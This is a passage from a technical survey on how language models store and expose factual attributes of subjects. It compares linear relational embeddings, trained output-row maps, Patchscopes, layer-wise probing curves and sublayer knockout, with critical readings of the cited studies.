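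The lowest-scoring relations mostly have names of people or companies as answers. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there may be too many possible answers for the model to encode them linearly at one layer. The number of answers can't be the whole explanation, because athletes' positions have only 14 possible answers and still score below universities.

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*. They built an "entity lens", a linear map that predicts how the model would continue a neutral prompt such as "France is known for". They fitted one lens per type of subject, such as countries or persons, without information about any specific relation. They then checked how highly the lens ranked the model's answer for each of 28 relations in Olmo-3-7B. This ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with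 LRE faithfulness. The researchers conclude that whether a linear map can read an answer depends largely on what the subject representation already holds, and less on the relation. That fits the contrast between capitals, which are among the first things a text mentions about a country, and fathers, whom texts about most people never mention. But a correlation of 0.74 leaves almost half of the variation in the relations' ranking unexplained, and a third factor, such as how common the answers are, could raise both scores. How often the facts appeared in training also matters (see the section on popularity).

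The 6% for chief executives is hard to interpret, since GPT-J gives the correct answer for 69 companies. Hernandez and colleagues take the failure as a sign of nonlinear processing, because none of the other linear methods they tried, including a regression from $s$ to $o$, did better. But the regression was bound to do badly because it had only eight examples, each a single pair of vectors, while a Jacobian supplies nearly 17 million slopes per example. The result shows that the model's own computation of the name is not close to linear, but it doesn't rule out a linear map that could find the name.

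High scores also need checking. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) fitted affine maps to relations in Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, and warns that faithfulness can look high when the model and the map both keep returning the same default answer. The 17% at $\beta = 0$ measures this effect. A study should therefore report how often the offset alone matches the model's answer for each relation.

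*Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) found that in GPT-J and Llama-7b, the average Jacobian without the offset did nearly as well as the full map for relations between word forms.

### The attribute lens

Once an experimenter has the LRE for a relation, they can apply it to any internal vector $h$ and look at the top tokens of $D(\mathrm{LRE}(h))$. Hernandez and colleagues call this an attribute lens. Replacing the LRE with the identity gives the ordinary vocabulary projection, which shows what the model may say next. The attribute lens instead shows what the model might say if the prompt had asked about, for example, the person's university.

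The lens recovered both Bill Bradley's sport and his university from the same vectors, and it recovered the true capital when the prompt repeated a false one. In another version of that second test, the prompt stated the falsehood once and then told the model to repeat it exactly. The model ranked the true answer first in 3% of 11,891 cases, while the lens ranked it first in 63% and among the top three in 78%.

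As with probes, it's safer to fit a separate map at each layer when comparing layers.

### One map for several relations

An LRE for nationality may not be specific to nationality. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues, 2025) applied the map for each relation to the subjects of every other relation, where a map specific to its own relation would fail. Most maps worked best on their own relation, but there were clear groups of relations whose maps were interchangeable.

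One block contained three relations about the gender that people associate with a character trait, a university degree or an occupation. Each of their maps scored around 65% on any of the three, and the occupation map did better on character traits than the character-trait map did. Relations whose answer is a country, such as the country of a landmark or a city, formed another block. Some overlaps had nothing to do with meaning. The map for a word's first letter worked on superlatives, probably because "strongest" often starts with the same token as "strong". Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps extract broad properties, such as "the country connected with this thing", instead of specific relations. They saw the same blocks in GPT-J, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-NeoX-20B.

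A map fitted on citizenship may instead return the country most closely connected with the person, which could be the country of birth or the one where the person became famous. High faithfulness on ordinary cases, where these countries are the same, can't distinguish between these possibilities. Testing the map on dishes and landmarks would show how general it is, and testing it on people born outside their country of citizenship would show which country it returns.

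The overlap also makes the maps easy to compress. The 47 matrices for GPT-J contain about 788 million numbers. Christ and colleagues trained a tensor network, a small set of shared parameters from which one can compute the matrix for any relation. With fewer than a million parameters, it got better average scores than the Jacobian method. The comparison is biased in the network's favor, because it was trained on correct answers and its compression scores apparently include subjects from its training data. On held-out subjects from an extended set of 79 relations, it averaged 42%, compared with 30% for always giving the most common answer. It did worse than this baseline on 22 of the 79 relations. It could also produce maps for relations it wasn't trained on, but only when they were close in meaning to relations in its training data.

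Christ and colleagues' version of the Jacobian method averaged 41%, well below the 59% in the original study. They scored against correct answers instead of the model's own answers. They also describe the map without a scaling factor, and 41% is close to the 43% that Hernandez and colleagues found with $\beta = 1$.

### Training a map to the answer's output row

Ravfogel and colleagues trained a map from the subject representation straight to the answer's row in the prediction head's matrix. For a subject with vector $s$ whose answer begins with token $t$, training minimizes

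$$1 - \cos\big(A B s + b,\; D_t\big)$$

where $D_t$ is the token's row. The matrix is the product of two thinner matrices, $A$ and $B$, which limits its rank to 512 and reduces the number of weights. The cosine ignores length. Ravfogel and colleagues chose it after finding that a map trained on squared error produced vectors that were much too short. At test time, they ranked every token in the vocabulary by how well its row matches the map's output.

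They report Hits@1, the share of subjects for which the right token ranks first, and mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average of one divided by the right token's rank. Second place counts for 0.5 and tenth place for 0.1, so MRR gives partial credit when the right answer, "France", ranks just behind "Belgium".

The experiment covered five models and 42 relations in five categories of subject. Each cell below gives the MRR at layer 0, where the vectors are input embeddings, then the MRR at the best layer, with the number of that layer in brackets:

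| Model and number of layers | People | Companies | Buildings | Films | Programming languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, 24 | 0.44, 0.64 (24) | 0.44, 0.57 (24) | 0.48, 0.58 (24) | 0.32, 0.38 (24) | 0.45, 0.53 (24) |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 16 | 0.42, 0.67 (12) | 0.34, 0.54 (16) | 0.30, 0.47 (16) | 0.25, 0.39 (12) | 0.43, 0.52 (8) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 32 | 0.44, 0.70 (28) | 0.36, 0.58 (24) | 0.31, 0.55 (32) | 0.26, 0.46 (28) | 0.47, 0.55 (8) |
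| Qwen3-14B, 40 | 0.47, 0.71 (36) | 0.46, 0.64 (36) | 0.49, 0.67 (40) | 0.35, 0.51 (36) | 0.48, 0.61 (12) |
| Phi-4, 40 | 0.44, 0.71 (12) | 0.36, 0.57 (40) | 0.30, 0.54 (40) | 0.26, 0.43 (16) | 0.44, 0.55 (12) |

For people, the average over the models rises from 0.44 to 0.69. The gain is the better measure of what the layers add, because the offset $b$ can produce the most common answer without using the vector. The relations for people include gender and century of birth, where one answer may be very common. Programming languages gain the least, about 0.10. In Qwen3-14B, gender and country of birth were among the easier relations for people, and religion and occupation were among the harder ones.

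In Ravfogel and colleagues' results, the best layer ranges from a quarter of the way through the network to the very top. They summarize it as lying roughly 50% to 80% of the way through, but only four of the 25 best layers fall in that range, while 16 are higher and five are lower. The scores level off in the upper half of the network, so small random differences can decide which layer scores highest. This may be why the best layer for people is 12 in Phi-4 and 36 in Qwen3-14B, although both models have 40 layers and reach the same score. Every best layer in the table is a multiple of four, which suggests a coarser search than the layer-by-layer one the paper describes. The data have only a training group and a test group, so the same subjects were used to choose the best layer and to score it.

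The T-REx replication gives a clearer comparison with guessing. Hits@1 at the best layer was 0.53 to 0.55, compared with 0.14 to 0.18 for always giving the most common answer. The combined score peaked about 75% of the way through the layers in all three models. These maps take the average over the name's tokens as input, so the result does not directly test the last token.

### Why the two studies differ on output rows

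Ravfogel and colleagues show that a linear map often leads from the subject representation to the answer's output row. They write that Hernandez and colleagues found no linear encoding of the output rows, and they attribute the difference to their own larger training sets and cosine objective. But Hernandez and colleagues didn't test for such a map. They used the output rows as a baseline for editing, replacing a subject's vector with the row for "guitar", for instance, and checking whether the model then answered "guitar". This worked less well than inserting the vector of a real guitarist, which shows that an answer's row can't stand in for a subject representation, because a subject representation also has to work as input to the later layers.

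They also call their target strictly more demanding than an LRE's. That is true in training, where the map has to approximate a particular row, but at test time the methods do almost the same thing, since both apply a matrix and an offset to $s$ and see which row of the prediction head fits best. The main difference is that an LRE's matrix comes from the model's slopes, while a trained map's is learned from hundreds of correct answers. A good LRE score is therefore some evidence that the model itself processes the relation roughly linearly. A trained map can use anything in the vector that predicts the correct answers, including the name patterns that make ordinary probes hard to interpret.

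### A subject vector as a sum of attribute vectors

Ravfogel and colleagues offer a theory of why linear maps should work. In the model they describe, the subject's vector contains all the answers, and the MLP sublayers only select one instead of storing the facts.

Suppose there are $N$ possible answers and $R$ relations. Each answer $a$ gets a code $v_a$, a list of $6\log_2 N$ numbers that are all $+1$ or $-1$. Random codes of this length are different enough for a model to tell all $N$ apart. The subject's vector has one block for each relation, and each block holds the code of the answer:

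$$x_s = \sum_{r=1}^{R} P_r\, v_{g_r(s)}$$

Here $g_r(s)$ is the subject's answer for relation $r$, and $P_r$ places that answer's code in block $r$. For Miles Davis, one block would hold the code for "trumpet" and another the code for "American". A linear map can read the answer to a relation by copying out that relation's block.

The MLP selects a block with a simple gate. When the prompt asks for relation $j$, the MLP computes for each block $r$

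$$[v - f_r(j)]_+ - [-v - f_r(j)]_+$$

where $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative numbers with zero. The gate $f_r(j)$ is 0 if $r$ is the requested relation and at least 2 otherwise. With a gate of 0, the expression returns $v$ unchanged. With a gate of 2 or more, both brackets contain only negative numbers, because the entries of $v$ are never larger than 1, and the block disappears.

The construction needs $6R\log_2 N + 1$ dimensions. With 4,096 possible answers per relation, that is 72 dimensions for each relation, so a vector as wide as GPT-J's could hold 56 relations. Fewer dimensions can be enough. When Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects, 128 dimensions were sufficient for 16 relations. Chains of relations, such as "the mother of the wife of", need far more dimensions, because a vector that stores the answer to every chain of $k$ steps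 must hold $R^k$ answers. The model can avoid this by writing out the intermediate answer.

Several experiments suggest that models learn this kind of solution in training. In models with enough dimensions, a linear map for each relation recovered nearly all the answers from the subject vectors. Ravfogel and colleagues also froze a trained model, invented new facts, and calculated subject vectors that would encode them. Without further training, the model answered questions about the new facts with substantial accuracy, so its MLP can't have been just a table of the old ones. Models with too few dimensions made the mistakes the theory predicts. With 48 dimensions, a model got 59% of the facts right, and 84% of its errors were the right subject's answer to a different relation, compared with 0.4% if the errors were random.

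The theory describes a single layer and single-token subjects, so extending it to GPT-J or Llama is a large step. A real subject representation forms over many layers, and for pretrained models the paper shows only that linear maps can read the answers. This result fits the theory, but it would also fit a vector that held a few broad properties from which many answers follow. The interchangeable maps that Christ and colleagues found suggest such sharing, at least for countries and gender. The two views could be reconciled, since storing the same country in three separate blocks would be redundant. Ravfogel and colleagues also expect real vectors to be encoded in a way that takes advantage of correlations between relations, which their random facts exclude by design.

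### Inserting the vector into a new prompt

Patchscopes, the method that Ghandeharioun and colleagues used to get descriptions of Alexander the Great, can also read a specific attribute. To read a country's largest city, the experimenter runs the model on text that mentions the United States and saves the vector at "States". The experimenter then runs the model on "The largest city in x", replaces the vector at "x" with the saved one at some layer, and lets the model continue the text. The reading counts as correct if the continuation contains "New York City". This method needs no training and no list of answers, and it can use the model's nonlinear processing.

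Ghandeharioun and colleagues compared it with a logistic regression probe in GPT-J, on facts from the dataset of Hernandez and colleagues that GPT-J could complete. The scores for the seven factual relations are averages over the layers from which they took the vector:

| Relation | Probe | Patchscope |
|---|---|---|
| Company's chief executive | 5.0% | 47.8% |
| Food's country of origin | 5.1% | 63.8% |
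| Country's currency | 17.7% | 51.0% |
| Product's maker | 58.9% | 63.2% |
| Star's constellation | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| Athlete's sport | 53.8% | 46.3% |
| Athlete's position | 75.9% | 72.2% |

The comparison between the probe and the Patchscope is lopsided, so the result for chief executives is weaker evidence about why the LRE failed than it appears. The probe could choose only among answers in its training data, so it couldn't name an executive who first appeared in the test. Half of the 12 tasks in the full comparison had fewer than 40 examples. The probe also had one guess, whereas the Patchscope counted as correct if the answer appeared anywhere in the next 20 tokens for *any* insertion layer, which for GPT-J allowed up to 28 attempts per vector.

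The larger problem, as with the descriptions of Alexander the Great, is that the layers after the insertion can add information the vector lacked. As Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge, if the vector is inserted at an early layer, merely identifying Microsoft could be enough for the model to recall its chief executive afresh. The Patchscope's clearest advantage over the probe was in early source layers, where one would expect fresh recall to help most.

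Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested how much such readings reveal beyond the input text. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the text and the question, with no internal vector. Over six of the same relations, it answered 64% correctly, while Patchscopes averaged 38%. With Ministral-8B-Instruct, the figures were 68% and 27%. A high Patchscopes score on these data therefore needn't reflect anything beyond the subject's identity. Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the input text from a single vector, and had Llama answer from the reconstruction. This roughly matched Patchscopes on half of the relations, but for athletes' sports it scored only 49%, compared with 73% for Patchscopes.

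They then set up cases where the model producing the description had learned facts that the model under study had not. The descriptions often still contained those facts. This is a strong argument against using a larger model to find out what a smaller one has learned. The problem is harder to detect when a model describes its own vectors, because the facts it recalls match the facts stored in the vectors.

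Inserting the vector at a late layer leaves fewer layers in which to look up the fact, but the tokens that follow can still attend to the original "x" in the layers below. Ghandeharioun and colleagues saw descriptions of Paris Hilton turn into statements that x is a placeholder. This interference affects only generated tokens after the first, so an experimenter interested in stored attributes could insert the vector no earlier than the layer it came from and score just the next token. However, correct answers beginning with "the" or "called" would then count as failures.

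### What a failure means for each method

| | LRE | Trained map to output row | Patchscope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption | The model's path from subject to answer is roughly linear | A linear map can turn the vector into the answer's direction | The model can use the vector in a new context |
| Data | About eight facts, and access to gradients | Usually hundreds of subjects per relation | A prompt; answers only for scoring |
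| Possible causes of failure | Nonlinear path, poor slope estimate, wrong layer | Nonlinear storage, too few subjects, fact unknown to the model | Wrong insertion layer, interference from the placeholder, awkward prompt |
| Possible false success | Default answer, related property | Name patterns, common answer | Recall after the insertion |

In the nationality study, a trained map to output rows adds little to an ordinary probe, because only the rows for the 20 countries matter. The map is useful for relations such as city of birth, where many test answers never occur in training. An LRE is worth fitting even for nationality, because eight people are enough to fit it and all the others can be used for testing.

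Disagreements between the methods can be informative. Suppose a Patchscope produces the right country from layer 3 onwards, the trained map succeeds from layer 8, and the LRE never does better than its offset. Most likely, the vector carries the person's identity by layer 3 and their nationality in a linearly readable form by layer 8, and the model computes its answer from there nonlinearly. If the Patchscope is the only method that succeeds at any layer, the vector may contain only the person's identity.

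## Drawing and interpreting a curve of attribute content across layers

Vocabulary projections, probes and fitted maps all give a reading at each layer, which can be plotted against depth as a curve. If the curve rises between layers 5 and 10, the model may be looking up the attribute there, but the rise can also have other causes.

### Three causes of a rise

The curve may rise because the attribute first appears in the representation at those layers. For example, a linear reader may be able to separate Italians from Argentinians with Italian names after layer 10 but not before layer 5. The attribute may also have been present earlier and grown stronger relative to the rest of the vector, or it may have moved into directions that the reader uses.

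Three tests help separate these causes: fitting a new probe at each layer, applying one layer's probe to other layers, and measuring what each layer adds along a fixed direction.

| Test | Newly arrives | Grows stronger | Changes form |
|---|---|---|---|
| New probe at each layer | Accuracy rises | Roughly flat | Roughly flat |
| Late probe on earlier layers | Poor before the rise | Accurate, with smaller scores | Poor before the change |
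| Early probe on later layers | Poor | Stays accurate | Gets worse |
| Updates along the late probe's direction | Separate people whom no earlier probe could | Widen existing differences | Create differences that earlier probes found in other directions |

Real curves usually mix these patterns. "Arrives" also has a limited meaning, because a bare name already determines everything the model can recall about the person. If a layer turns a nonlinear code into a linear one, the tests will count that as an arrival. *Character Information in Language Models*, for example, found that in larger models the position where the answer is due held more linearly readable information about a word's letters than the word's own tokens did. The paper leaves open whether the model computed the extra information, combined it from several tokens or only reformatted it.

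### Moving a probe between layers

Testing every layer's probe on every layer's vectors gives a square table. The diagonal is the usual curve, where each layer has its own probe, and each row shows how well one fixed probe works on the vectors from every layer.

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) includes such a table for Gemma-3-27B. The probes predicted how strongly the model prefers a task, which isn't a fact about a subject, but the method is the same. With a separate probe trained at each layer, the correlation between predicted and actual preferences was about 0.6 at layer 2 and rose smoothly to 0.83 around layer 30. Probes trained at any layer from about 26 onwards also worked well on the other layers in that range. Early-layer probes did poorly on late layers, late-layer probes did poorly on early layers, and the directions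 of the two groups were close to orthogonal. Much of the preference information was therefore readable in early layers, but in a different form than in late layers.

Finding different probe directions at two layers doesn't by itself show that the model changed how it represents the attribute. If several directions carry the same information, the two probes may have learned different ones. When Gilg and colleagues removed the best direction at layer 32 and trained a new probe, it did almost as well on similar tasks.

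*Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) avoids that choice by using the difference between the average vectors of sentences with and without a concept. For 17 concepts in 29 models, Henry compared the direction of this difference at the start and end of each concept's main region of layers. The average cosine between the two was 0.285, whereas estimation error alone would give 0.970. Henry describes this change as rotation, but notes that the direction was measured separately at each layer and no motion was observed.

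A low cosine between an attribute's directions at two layers can result from added information as well as from rotation. Suppose Italians differ from other people by (1, 0) at layer 5, and later layers add a second difference, making it (1, 3). The cosine between the two is 0.32, although the original difference is still there. A probe trained on the first coordinate at layer 5 would still work at the later layer, but it would fail after a true rotation. The transfer test is therefore more informative than the cosine.

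Henry also tested whether it's better to probe after the direction settles. A probe taken just after the region where the direction rotates outperformed one from the layer of greatest separation in 69% of 493 cases. But it outperformed probes from control layers of similar depth in only 53% of cases, no better than chance. The advantage came from probing later in the network, not from waiting for the rotation to end.

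A fixed probe needs one correction before it moves to another layer. Vectors at different layers have different averages, so a probe's offset can be wrong even if its direction is right. Google DeepMind therefore subtracted each layer's average vector before applying the layer-16 sports classifier to earlier layers:

$$\text{score}^{\ell}(s) = w\cdot\big(x_s^{\ell} - \bar{x}^{\ell}\big)$$

Here $w$ is the fixed direction, $x_s^{\ell}$ is the vector of athlete $s$ at layer $\ell$, and $\bar{x}^{\ell}$ is the average over athletes. The formula is equivalent to letting every layer between $\ell$ and 16 contribute only its average. An accuracy of 90% at layer 6 means that the layer-16 reader can classify nine in ten athletes correctly without anything athlete-specific that later layers add.

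### Measuring what each layer adds

Because the vector is a running total, the score along a fixed direction is a running total too:

$$w\cdot x^{L} = w\cdot x^{0} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} w\cdot\big(a^{\ell} + m^{\ell}\big)$$

Each term of the sum gives one layer's contribution. An experimenter should subtract each layer's average contribution over all subjects, since a layer that promotes "Italy" equally for every subject doesn't help identify which subjects are Italian.

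A layer that makes a large contribution may be adding new information or boosting what is already there. Google DeepMind had to distinguish the two in Pythia 2.8B. The classifier's accuracy had largely levelled off by layer 8, yet the MLP sublayers of layers 8, 11 and 13 still had a strong effect on what the layer-16 attention head read. The team hypothesized that the earlier layers look up the sport and these later ones boost it. Boosting makes the model more confident in the right sport but doesn't change which sport it ranks first. The team therefore measured accuracy instead of loss, because loss also improves with confidence.

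Boosting may not be the whole explanation. In a simplified version of the network, accuracy was 85% if the lookup stopped at layer 6 and 94% if it included enough later layers. A pure boost could not produce this gain, because it would leave the misclassified athletes misclassified. The later layers may have looked up some sports themselves, or moved the information into the form the layer-16 head reads. A new probe at each layer would help distinguish these possibilities. Checking individual subjects would also help, because a boosting layer adds most for people who already score high, while a lookup also corrects people who scored on the wrong side.

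The scale of the vectors is another complication, as an invented example shows. Each athlete's vector has a component along a fixed direction $u$, positive for basketball and negative for baseball. The rest of the vector is the same for everyone and points along $v$, at right angles to $u$. One athlete in ten has the wrong sign. The output matrix's row for "basketball" is $10u$ and its row for "the" is $4v$, and the model divides the vector by its length before scoring tokens. For a basketball player with the right sign:

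| | Layer 10 | Layer 15 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component along $u$ | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| Component along $v$ | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Length of the vector | 10.2 | 20.4 | 23.3 |
| Token score for "basketball" | 2.0 | 2.0 | 5.1 |
| Token score for "the" | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| Probe accuracy, all athletes | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Between layers 10 and 15, the whole vector doubles, and so does the raw score along $u$, but the token scores and the probe's accuracy stay the same. Between layers 15 and 20, only the sport component grows. "Basketball" overtakes "the" in the vocabulary projection, while the probe's accuracy stays at 90% because every subject remains on the same side of its decision boundary. A vocabulary curve would show the sport appearing at layer 20, although the probe could already detect it at layer 10 and its direction never changed.

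Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found that vectors grow rapidly through the layers of Llama 3.1 70B on maths problems. Around the middle of the network, the size of each layer's update relative to the vector's length dropped sharply, and the updates changed from mostly opposing the existing vector to mostly reinforcing it. These measurements are averages over all directions, so they can't show whether a layer boosts nationality in particular, but they make boosting a likely reason for rises in the curve in the upper half of the network.

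*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept's "belief point" as the layer where the average probe score of examples containing the concept rises most in one step. A raw score can mislead here, because longer vectors could produce such a jump without any change in how readable the concept is. Dividing the score by the average vector length, or by the spread of scores within each group, removes the effect of uniform growth in vector length.

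### Why the vocabulary curve can keep rising

In the example, the vocabulary curve rises late because the sport grows stronger relative to the rest. A vocabulary curve can also rise because the attribute's direction turns towards the rows of the output matrix.

Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, found a late change of this kind for mathematical concepts. The study represented each concept by the average internal vector of texts about it, minus the average over all concepts. In four models, this direction distinguished the concept's texts from other texts about equally well at all depths from a quarter of the way through the network to the second-to-last layer. Over the same depths, it increasingly matched the direction that most increases the probability of the concept's name. In a 64-layer model, for concepts with single-token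 names, the correct name's direction was the closest match among 12 names in 14% of cases at layer 20, 27% at layer 40 and 82% at layer 60 (chance was 8%). Some of this increase could come from better estimates, because the comparison used an average estimate of how later layers transform each direction, which may be less accurate in early layers.

Part of the late rise may also come from the late layers preparing to predict the next word. Csordás and colleagues found that projections in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B came steadily closer to the final prediction, but that skipping those layers at earlier positions had little effect on predictions at later positions. If this also holds for names, much of the late rise at "Montana" contributes little to answering a question about him.

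To compare the curves fairly, both readers should choose among the same 20 countries for the same people. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains a probe at every layer and also computes a margin from the vocabulary projection:

$$\Delta M_{\ell} = z_{\ell}(y^{*}) - \max_{y\neq y^{*}} z_{\ell}(y)$$

where $z_{\ell}(y)$ is the score of answer $y$ and $y^{*}$ is the right answer. For nationality, $y$ would range over the 20 countries. A positive margin means that the projection picks the right one. This removes competition from words like "the", so if the curve still rises after the probe's has flattened, growth relative to such words can't be the reason.

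If the probe succeeds and the projection fails, the attribute is linearly readable but not in the output matrix's format. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026), a study of counting, reports a probe with an $R^2$ of 0.997 on vectors from which the projection gave the right count at most 23.4% of the time. The probe's directions were orthogonal to the output rows. The vectors used in this test were averages over several positions, which don't occur at any single position in the model. But even at the position that generates the answer, the projection was right only 41.6% of the time.

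When the probe is more accurate than the projection, the model may still be using the attribute, since an attention head can read directions that the output matrix doesn't. The model may also have already finished looking the attribute up. A late rise in the projection's accuracy is easier to explain with the cosine between the probe's direction for Italy and the difference between Italy's output row and the average row of the other countries. If the cosine increases across layers, the probe's direction is probably turning towards the output direction. If the cosine stays the same while the representation's component along the probe's direction grows, the attribute is getting stronger. When the projection is more accurate than the probe, the probe's training is usually at fault, because a linear probe could have learned to copy the projection's choice among the countries.

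### Comparing models of different depth

Curves from different models should use the fraction of depth, $\ell/L$, as the horizontal axis, because layer 20 is near the middle of a 48-layer model but close to the end of a 28-layer one. Csordás and colleagues found some evidence for this scale when they trained linear maps to predict the vectors of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Layers at the same fraction of depth matched best.

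Plotting a curve against layer number rather than fraction of depth can change the conclusion. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) trained a classifier on all layers at once. At the last token of an entity's name, the classifier relied most on layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 18 in Qwen2.5-7B. These peaks are four layers apart, but Llama has 32 layers and Qwen has 28, so they fall at 44% and 64% of depth.

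Plotting depth as a fraction doesn't always align the curves of different models, though. In *END* (2025), a probe for irrelevant context worked best around layers 10 to 15 in both the 32-layer and the 80-layer version of Llama 3, which is roughly 31% to 47% of the way through the smaller model and 13% to 19% through the larger. Some early processing may take a similar number of layers however deep the model is, so it's best to report the layer number as well. Precision also depends on how closely spaced the measured layers are. *Character Information in Language Models* read 12 layers per model, which locates a rise only to within about 8% of depth.

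### Best layers, plateaus and averages

Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, measured the excess that comes from choosing the best layer on test data as

$$\pi = \max_{\ell} M_{\ell}^{\text{test}} - M_{\hat{\ell}}^{\text{test}}$$

where $M_{\ell}^{\text{test}}$ is the test score at layer $\ell$ and $\hat{\ell}$ is the layer chosen on separate validation data. In models of brain recordings, the excess averaged 0.034 and reached 0.191. In 9 of 36 comparisons, it reversed the answer to whether an inner layer beat the output layer.

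The bias is often smaller in language models. *Character Information in Language Models* found a bias of 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports almost none, but the check it describes varied the number of dimensions the probe used, so it is weak evidence about the bias from choosing a layer. The bias depends on how noisy the scores are and how many layers are compared, so a study with 50 people per country should measure its own bias.

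The best layer can be poorly determined even when its score is unbiased. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026), the scores of the three best candidate layers in each model differed by less than 0.015. The curve from Gilg and colleagues reached 0.835 at layer 29 for one token position and 0.825 at layer 32 for another, both within a plateau from layer 26 to 35. Saying that the information "peaks at layer 29" would overstate the precision of the data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) takes the earliest layer with the highest cross-validated training score, but on a plateau a tiny difference in score can still move that choice by several layers. A more stable method is to take the earliest layer whose score is within one standard error of the best and report the whole range of layers that qualify.

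The start of the rise is more useful than the peak for finding when an attribute becomes readable. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) reports the first layer with at least 60% accuracy and the share of layers that reach it. That threshold suits a task with two classes. For nationality, a better threshold is halfway between the name-only probe's accuracy and the plateau, which would be 68% with the invented scores of 58% and 78% from the nationality example.

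A flat curve can also mean that the task is too easy. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026), probes on one set of examples were almost perfect at every layer of GPT-2 Small and BERT-base. On a harder set, performance varied by layer, and the best layer was 1 or 2 in five of eight cases.

Averaging curves across relations can produce a shape that none of the individual curves has. If accuracy jumps from 20% to 80% at layer 6 for one relation and at layer 18 for another, the average stays at 50% for 12 layers. Palit and colleagues reported a similar gap in Gemma-2-2B, with the steepest rise at layer 14 for truthfulness and layer 22 for toxicity. Hochman and colleagues also found that relations need different layers and that their order varies between models. The individual curves should therefore appear alongside any average.

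The curve needs error bars labeled with what they measure. Those in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) show one standard deviation across three random seeds and, according to the caption, aren't confidence intervals. Variation between seeds doesn't show how much the result would change with different people. To estimate that, an experimenter can resample the results for the people in the test set many times, keeping each person's results from all layers together, and redraw the curve each time. This gives a margin of error for the difference between two layers and for the layer where the rise begins. If that layer ranges from 6 to 11 across the redrawn curves, the data can't support a claim that the rise begins at layer 8.

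## Finding which sublayers add the attributes, and how models differ

A curve can show that an attribute becomes readable between layers 5 and 10, but it can't separate the contributions of the attention and MLP sublayers within each layer. To separate them, an experimenter can remove the output of one kind of sublayer and measure how much less the curve rises.

### Sublayer knockout in GPT-2 and GPT-J

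Geva and colleagues did this with the attributes rate, the share of top-scoring vocabulary tokens related to the subject. Their method, sublayer knockout, works as follows:

1. Run the model normally and record the attributes rate of the subject representation at a layer where it is high. They chose layer 40 of 48 in GPT-2 and layer 22 of 28 in GPT-J.
2. Pick a starting layer $\ell$. In a second run, set the MLP outputs at the subject's last token to zero for ten consecutive layers, so that $m_i^{\ell'} = 0$ for $\ell' = \ell, \dots, \min(\ell+9, L)$. Leave attention at that position, and both sublayers at all other positions, switched on.
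3. Measure the rate at the chosen upper layer again.
4. Repeat for other starting layers, then do the same with the attention outputs.

Cancelling the early MLP sublayers lowered GPT-2's rate at layer 40 by about 88% on average, while cancelling attention lowered it by less than 30%. If the normal rate is close to 50%, it drops to about 6% with the MLP sublayers cancelled, hardly more than the 4.1% from the mean input embedding of the name, and stays at or above 35% with attention cancelled. The trends were similar in GPT-J and at other layers of GPT-2.

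The 88% measures how much the related words depend on the early MLP sublayers, not what share of the words those sublayers wrote. Zeroing an early MLP sublayer removes what it writes, but it also changes the input to every later sublayer, which may then write something different. In GPT-2, an MLP sublayer also reads the attention output of its own layer, so cancelling attention changes the MLPs' input too. Because of these indirect effects, the percentages aren't shares of a total.

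Geva and colleagues inspected the largest MLP contributions in GPT-2, and their examples show that some early MLPs add related words directly. Besides the Apple-related vector for Beats Music, they found one in layer 4 for the ice hockey player Brett Hull that pointed towards Hockey, NHL and League, and one in layer 1 for the rocket company United Launch Alliance that pointed towards rockets, aircraft and aerospace. These examples were found by hand, though, and some are quite unspecific. A vector in layer 10 for the English footballer Mark Walters favoured "midfielder" and "striker", but also "touchdowns" and "rebounds".

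### Seventeen models and the objects rate

Choe and colleagues tested whether the result holds outside the GPT models. Their 17 models, which have between 124 million and 14 billion parameters, include five GPT models, three from Meta's LLaMA 3 series, five from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 series, and four DeepSeek-R1 distilled models. The distilled models are Qwen or LLaMA models that DeepSeek trained further on the output of its own larger model. The researchers used 100 CounterFact facts that the models completed correctly and concentrated on the subject's last token.

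They ran three tests. The restoration test is causal tracing, applied to the output of one sublayer at a time. The severing test starts from a restored vector but holds one sublayer at its corrupted value. If this shrinks the recovery, the recovery depended on that sublayer. The third test is a knockout like the one above, but over five consecutive layers.

For the knockout, they replaced the attributes rate with an objects rate. They argued that larger models often produce words that fit the subject but don't appear on the list, and that exact matching counts these as failures. They therefore compared each of the model's top 50 tokens with every candidate word using Sentence-BERT, a model that gives texts of similar meaning similar vectors. A token counts if its cosine similarity to any candidate is at least 0.7:

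$$\text{objects rate} = \frac{\big|\{t \in T : \max_{o \in O} \mathrm{sim}(t,o) \ge 0.7\}\big|}{|T|} \times 100$$

where $T$ is the set of 50 tokens and $O$ is the candidate list. By this rule "laptop" matches "computer" (0.71), while "cinema" just fails to match "movie" (0.68). The paper describes the 50 tokens as the model's output, whereas Geva and colleagues read theirs from the subject representation at a chosen layer. The objects rate may therefore reflect later processing as well as enrichment.

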